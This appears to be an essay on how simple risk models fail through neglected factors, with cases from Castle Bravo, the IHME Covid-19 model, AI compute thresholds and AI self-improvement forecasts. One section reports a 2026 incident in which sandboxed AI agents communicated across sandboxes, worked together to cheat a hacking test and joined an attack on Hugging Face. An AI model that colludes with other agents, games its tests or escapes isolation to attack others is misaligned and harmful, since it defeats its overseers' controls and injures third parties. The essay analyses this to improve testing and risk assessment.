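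One reply is that ignoring the formula also requires a guess. Someone who accepts one in a million as the total risk is assuming that the chance of a flaw, multiplied by the risk if a flaw exists, is close to zero. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports an extreme case, in which a physicist at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that its Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. Nobody could be that sure of having made no mistake. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that, because doing nothing is also a choice, people who can't avoid choosing have to work with rough probabilities based on expert judgement.

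Ord and colleagues also use the formula backwards, to find what someone would have to believe to accept a risk. In their Large Hadron Collider example, they assume that people would accept an expected loss of 1,000 lives and that a disaster would kill all 6.5 billion people then alive. The chance of a flaw multiplied by the risk of disaster given a flaw must then be below about 1.5 in ten million. If the chance of a flaw is one in 10,000, the risk given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They thought nobody should assume a figure that low without a substantive argument for it.

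These replies justify doubting a very low estimate, but they don't justify putting the risk at 1% if the argument fails. A better starting point is the risk the analyst would have estimated without the argument. If 10,000 similar activities have taken place without a disaster, one in 10,000 is a reasonable rough guess. A 1% chance that the argument is flawed then raises the one-in-a-million estimate to only two in a million. When there is no plausible mechanism at all, Ord and colleagues think the possible harms from acting and not acting balance out. For example, dropping a pencil might somehow destroy the world, but holding on to it might too.

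An analyst can reduce the chance of relying on a flawed argument by finding a second one that doesn't depend on the first. If two independent arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in 10,000. If the risk is 1% when both are flawed, the total risk in the original example falls from about one in 10,000 to two in a million. But if half of each argument's 1% chance of being flawed comes from a shared assumption, such as that an AI system's safeguards will hold, the total falls only to about one in 20,000.

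## When a neglected factor makes a simple model fail

A model that leaves out a real factor can forecast correctly almost every time and still lead to a bad decision. Suppose a group of hospitals plans for ransomware attacks on the assumption that its backups will survive. There is a 5% chance that the next attackers will destroy the backups, which would cost $100 million. Keeping another copy offline costs $2 million. Relying on the assumption has an expected cost of $5 million, so the hospitals should pay for the offline copy even though the assumption will probably hold.

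An omitted factor is dangerous when three things are true. It has a real chance of operating, it would carry the outcome across a line at which the decision changes, and being wrong on that side of the line costs much more than being wrong on the other. If p is the chance that the factor operates, L is the loss, e is the share of the loss that a precaution would prevent, and c is the cost of the precaution, then the precaution is worth taking when:

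p · e · L > c

If the offline copy prevents the whole loss, it is worth buying whenever p is above 2%, so the hospitals don't need to know whether p is 5% or 10%. This helps when nobody understands a factor well enough to model it. If p is 5%, the copy is worth buying even if it prevents only half the loss.

A good forecasting record is little reassurance here. If each attack had a 5% chance of destroying the backups, they would still survive ten attacks in a row about 60% of the time.

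A factor that fails any of the three conditions can stay out of the model. If the hospitals already keep an offline copy in case of fire, the risk to the ordinary backups doesn't change any decision. If losing the backups would cost only $3 million, the expected loss is $150,000, far less than the price of the copy. The test applies only to specific factors that someone has identified, so it doesn't replace the allowance that Ord and colleagues make for flaws nobody has found.

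### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Most of the lithium in its fuel was lithium-7, which the designers expected to be essentially inert, but it reacted and added greatly to the explosion. According to the website Nuclear Weapon Archive, the designers predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, and the bomb produced 15. Brookings gives a similar account, with a prediction of 5 to 6 megatons. People often blame the mistake about lithium for the fallout that reached inhabited islands.

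Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) disagree in their official history, *Castle Bravo*. The scientists running the test had also asked the designers for a maximum possible yield, and the designers' figure was about as large as the actual yield. The scientists used that maximum to plan the safety of their personnel and the most probable yield to plan the protection of equipment. Kunkle and Ristvet also argue that fallout would have reached the islands even if the bomb had performed as designed. They point to a later test of about 7 megatons, whose cloud was 45 miles wide after ten minutes and still growing fast.

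On this account, the error about lithium-7 ruined the yield forecast and made the fallout worse, but fallout from the top of the mushroom cloud would have endangered the islands even without that error. The planners assumed that debris carried into the stratosphere would stay there until it was too dispersed to do harm, so they modelled the source of the fallout as a column 15 miles wide that stopped at the base of the stratosphere. The real source was a cloud about 100 miles wide, and coarse particles fell out of it quickly. Dangerous fallout began to reach Rongelap Atoll, 110 miles away, within five hours. About 665 islanders received excessive doses of radiation.

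The planners had been cautious about the parameters in their model. They doubled the period of expected fallout from 6 hours to 12, counted smaller particles than before, and widened the danger area by 15° on each side instead of 10°. None of these margins helped, because the model left out debris from the stratosphere. Navy scientists used a simpler method, scaling up the measured fallout from a 1.1-kiloton test in Nevada, and also wrongly concluded that the inhabited atolls were far from any danger.

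The planners could have applied the three conditions with what they knew at the time. They had accounted for only about 5% of the debris from a 10.4-megaton test in 1952, and in July 1953 a scientist reported that some fallout might have come from the upper part of that cloud, so the factor had a real chance of operating. It would also have changed the decision, because the task force didn't allow the predicted danger area to include inhabited islands. The precaution was familiar too, since before the 1952 test officials had moved the people of the nearest inhabited atoll onto a ship for three days.

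### The IHME Covid-19 model

In March 2020 the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre at the University of Washington, began publishing forecasts of Covid-19 deaths in the United States. Its first model fitted an S-curve to total deaths over time, so predicted daily deaths rose and fell in a symmetrical bell shape. Data from places that had already passed their peak, at first mainly the Chinese city of Wuhan, helped to set the curve's shape. The model didn't represent how people infect one another.

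In mid-April 2020, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) forecast about 60,000 American deaths from COVID-19 by early August, using a model that left out transmission. The country passed that number before the end of April. In May, IHME added a model of transmission and more than doubled its forecast. By early August, the country had more than 150,000 deaths.

A simplified epidemic shows what the bell shape left out. Suppose each infected person infects two others, so deaths double with every round of infection. Restrictions then cut the number to 0.9, and deaths peak at D per round. The rounds before the peak add up to:

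D/2 + D/4 + D/8 + … = D

A symmetrical curve puts the same number after the peak, for a total of 3D. But if each person still infects 0.9 others, the rounds after the peak add up to:

0.9D + 0.81D + 0.73D + … = 9D

The true total is 11D, nearly four times as many. The symmetrical curve is right only if restrictions cut the number of new infections per infected person to 0.5. Leaving out transmission therefore meant assuming that restrictions would work about as well as they had in Wuhan, where they were much stricter.

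Leaving out transmission mattered most when officials were deciding whether to lift restrictions. If lifting them raises the reproduction number from 0.9 to 1.1, deaths start to rise again, and a curve that can only fall after its peak cannot predict this rise. Transmission mattered less for planning hospital beds over the following week or two, which was closer to the model's original purpose, because most of the patients had already been infected.

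### Thresholds based on training compute

Regulators also rely on simple models when they decide which AI systems need closer attention. A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required developers to report systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose system carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Both rules use training compute to predict how capable a system is, and neither counts the compute used when people run the system.

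That omission mattered less when systems answered immediately. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, did better the longer it worked on a problem, so two people using the same system could get quite different performance from it, depending on how long they let it run.

A model by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, gives a rough idea of the exchange rate. In their formula, the research work that AI can do is proportional to K · C^γ, where K is the computation spent on running AI, C is a measure of its capability, and γ is between about 0.15 and 0.3. They also estimate that C grows with training compute to the power 6.5. Multiplying the exponents, work grows with training compute to a power of between 1 and 2. Someone using a system trained with a tenth of the computation could therefore make up the difference by spending between 9 and 90 times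 as much on running it. (The range for γ combines two studies of older systems on different tasks, so it may not hold for current ones.)

A company with millions of users probably couldn't afford that for every request, but a criminal group with one valuable target might, and its system could be well below the legal threshold. A threat model that omits this factor can therefore miss a dangerous use that the law leaves unregulated.

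Lawmakers would do better to keep the simple threshold than to add users' spending to the formula. A developer can report training compute before releasing a system, but nobody knows at that point how much users will spend on running it. To cover systems that the threshold misses, lawmakers could add a second criterion, such as dangerously good performance in tests that let the system use a lot of compute. The AI Act already lets the European Commission designate systems below the threshold on other grounds.

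### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. It ran each agent in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate the agent from other systems. People who use such a setup assume each agent acts alone, which would let them judge the risk from many agents by studying one.

That assumption failed. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes communicated and worked together for days on ways to cheat the test. METR found that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI systems and datasets. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the attack. According to its technical report, OpenAI realised only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

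The independent evidence comes from two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who spent six days investigating at OpenAI, according to the opening of their report, which beSpacific (2026) reposted. OpenAI could remove information from the report, but the investigators wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except in cases they noted.

An example with invented numbers shows why contact between agents matters so much. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a one-in-1,000 chance of finding a way around some safeguard. There is a 70% chance that at least one succeeds, whether or not they can communicate. An average of 1.2 agents get past the safeguard if they are isolated, but the average rises to about 840 if the first to succeed can tell all the others.

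Tests of single agents would be unlikely to reveal this. With the same one-in-1,000 chance, 100 separate trials would produce no successes 90% of the time. Even a tester who measured that chance perfectly could underestimate the number of agents involved by a factor of 700. Testers could also have checked whether the sandboxes were separate and watched for contact between them, without having to predict what the agents would do. The burden of these checks would probably have been small compared with the harm from an attack on another company.

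### Can a trend line ignore AI's help with AI research?

Forecasters disagree about whether a similar omission will make extrapolations of AI capability trends fail. METR's trend line fails only if the help researchers get from AI starts to grow faster than it has in the past.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate how strong the feedback is. They asked when AI progress would keep speeding up even if developers stopped adding staff and computing power, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. Their condition is:

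return to research · gain in research from capability · gain in capability from algorithms > 1

They put the first number at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The last number is 6.5, which they get from the relationship between training compute and scores on Epoch's Capabilities Index. One point on the index is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. The condition holds if each extra point raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

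To see how close AI developers are to that threshold, the paper compares Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 16 points lower. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported an average uplift of 4. The uplift therefore grew by log(4)/16, or about 9%, per point. To reach the threshold, it would have needed to be almost 12.

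The 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising. If the gain rose steadily from zero, its latest value would be twice the average. The table applies this to three estimates of uplift: the survey's, Kwa's estimate from lines of code, and a lower one.

| Uplift over 16 points | Average gain per point | Latest gain if it rose steadily from zero |
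|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.7% | 17% |
| 2.5 | 5.7% | 11% |
| 2 | 4.3% | 9% |

The lower rows are probably closer to the truth. Cunningham and colleagues think the survey's figure, which could already put feedback above the 15% threshold, is very likely too high. They also think research output rises less than engineers' speed does, because engineers do only part of the work.

The threshold is uncertain too. The paper cites estimates of algorithmic progress from 2.5 to 10 times a year for the largest systems. If research effort triples each year, a rate of 2.5 raises the threshold to 18%, while a rate of 10 lowers it to 7%, which is below the paper's estimate of the current gain. Research effort may be growing faster than that. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. A note for METR (2026) by two of the same researchers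 calls the paper's calibration "very loose" and says a long and rapid acceleration can't be ruled out.

Feedback can also break a trend line before the feedback becomes self-sustaining. With a gain of 8.7% per point, the product in the condition is 0.56. A 1% improvement in algorithms then produces, through better AI, a further 0.56%, which produces another 0.32%, and so on. The total is 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3%. If the gain per point rose to 12%, still below the threshold, the total would be about 4.5%. This is the same kind of series as the one for infections, and its total grows without limit as the product approaches 1.

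*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that AI development could pass the point where feedback amplifies itself before anyone sees progress speed up, and could also progress rapidly without passing it. The observed trend in progress is therefore weak evidence of how strong the feedback is.

### What the laboratories report

Anthropic has given conflicting signals. It said it was well short of doubling its pace, but five months later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark has estimated a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028.

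These claims can all be true. METR notes that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others use it only when AI does all the work or when growth becomes faster than exponential. Under the first definition, the process began years ago, and the feedback can strengthen while Anthropic remains well short of twice its old pace.

Evidence from inside the companies shows increased use of AI more clearly than it shows faster research. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart on which the typical researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. A researcher might spend that much because the agents are very productive, or because a new system is expensive and the company pays. Cunningham and colleagues cite a more informative comparison, in which Claude's research decisions were better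 than those of Anthropic's own researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for systems released in 2025. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and better decisions speed up research only if people have the computing power to act on them.

AI may also be finding only the easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that picks the low-hanging apples and leaves the rest to people. The main paper makes a related argument about an algorithm with two parts, each accounting for half the cost of training. If AI makes one part 100 times as efficient, the total cost falls only to 50.5% of what it was, so overall efficiency doesn't quite double. Progress would speed up for a while and then slow down, unless AI began to improve the other part too.

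A planner only needs to know whether the chance of a trend line failing is large enough to matter, even if the evidence doesn't show that it is about to fail. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%, that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. If time horizons sped up by the same factor, a four-month doubling time would fall to 40 days. After a year, the horizon would be about 64 times as long as the trend line predicted.

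An 8% chance of a large error gives someone predicting next year's time horizon a reason to widen the range but keep the trend line. It would also justify a government that is deciding how soon it needs to be able to inspect AI companies in taking a precaution costing up to 8% of the loss it prevented. The loss could be large. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that AI able to build its successors could increase the risk of people losing control, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that a sudden acceleration would leave less time to add safeguards. A government can prepare for such an acceleration without a structural model of the feedback, but it would need one to estimate how much time it would have.

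### The objection from hindsight

Castle Bravo and the IHME model are persuasive examples partly because readers already know how they turned out. Most factors that modellers leave out never matter, and people rarely write about those. A model that included every feared factor would have too many parameters, most of them guesses, to be useful.

Some of the planners of Castle Bravo worried that large explosions would disturb the weather. The task force studied the question during the 1954 tests and found more high cloud but no significant change in showers. The staff weather officer, Commander Pate, had proposed relaxing the requirement for winds that blew fallout away from inhabited islands, because he thought those winds made unwanted weather more likely. He argued that the change would be safe because debris from large explosions stayed in the stratosphere. The task force kept the requirement,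 but his proposal shows how a precaution against one omitted factor can increase the danger from another.

One reply to the objection is that most factors people worry about would not change a decision, so nobody needs to model them. If a factor would change the decision, people can often guard against it without adding a parameter, as the hospitals do by keeping an offline copy. Asking only what people knew beforehand also reduces hindsight bias, and they did know about debris from the stratosphere.

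The cost of precautions still adds up. Suppose an analyst lists 30 factors, each with a possible loss of 100 and a precaution that costs 2. If each factor has a 5% chance of operating, the precautions cost 60 and prevent an expected loss of 150. If the true chance is 1%, they still cost 60 but prevent an expected loss of only 30, so an analyst who assumes 5% wastes money on every item. Because a large enough loss can justify almost any precaution, the estimates of loss need as much scrutiny as the probabilities. Recording how many of the feared factors later operated would show whether the usual 5% should have been 1%.

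People may also correct for the last surprise and miss the next one. After Castle Bravo, the designers widened their forecasts for the tests that followed. The table uses data from the Nuclear Weapon Archive to show their best guesses in megatons, with ranges in brackets.

| Test | Forecast before Bravo | Forecast after Bravo | Actual yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romeo | 4 (1.5–7) | 8 (1.5–15) | 11 |
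| Union | 3–4 (1–6) | 5–10 (1–18) | 6.9 |
| Nectar | 1.8 (1–2.5) | 2–3 (1–5) | 1.69 |
| Koon | 1 (0.33–2.5) | 1.5 (0.33–4) | 0.11 |

The wider ranges included the results for Romeo and Union, which fell outside the original ranges. For Nectar, the original guess was within about 6% of the result and the new one was too high. Koon's result fell below both ranges. Its designers had raised their forecast because of Bravo, but the bomb mostly failed, reportedly because radiation from its first stage heated the second stage too early.
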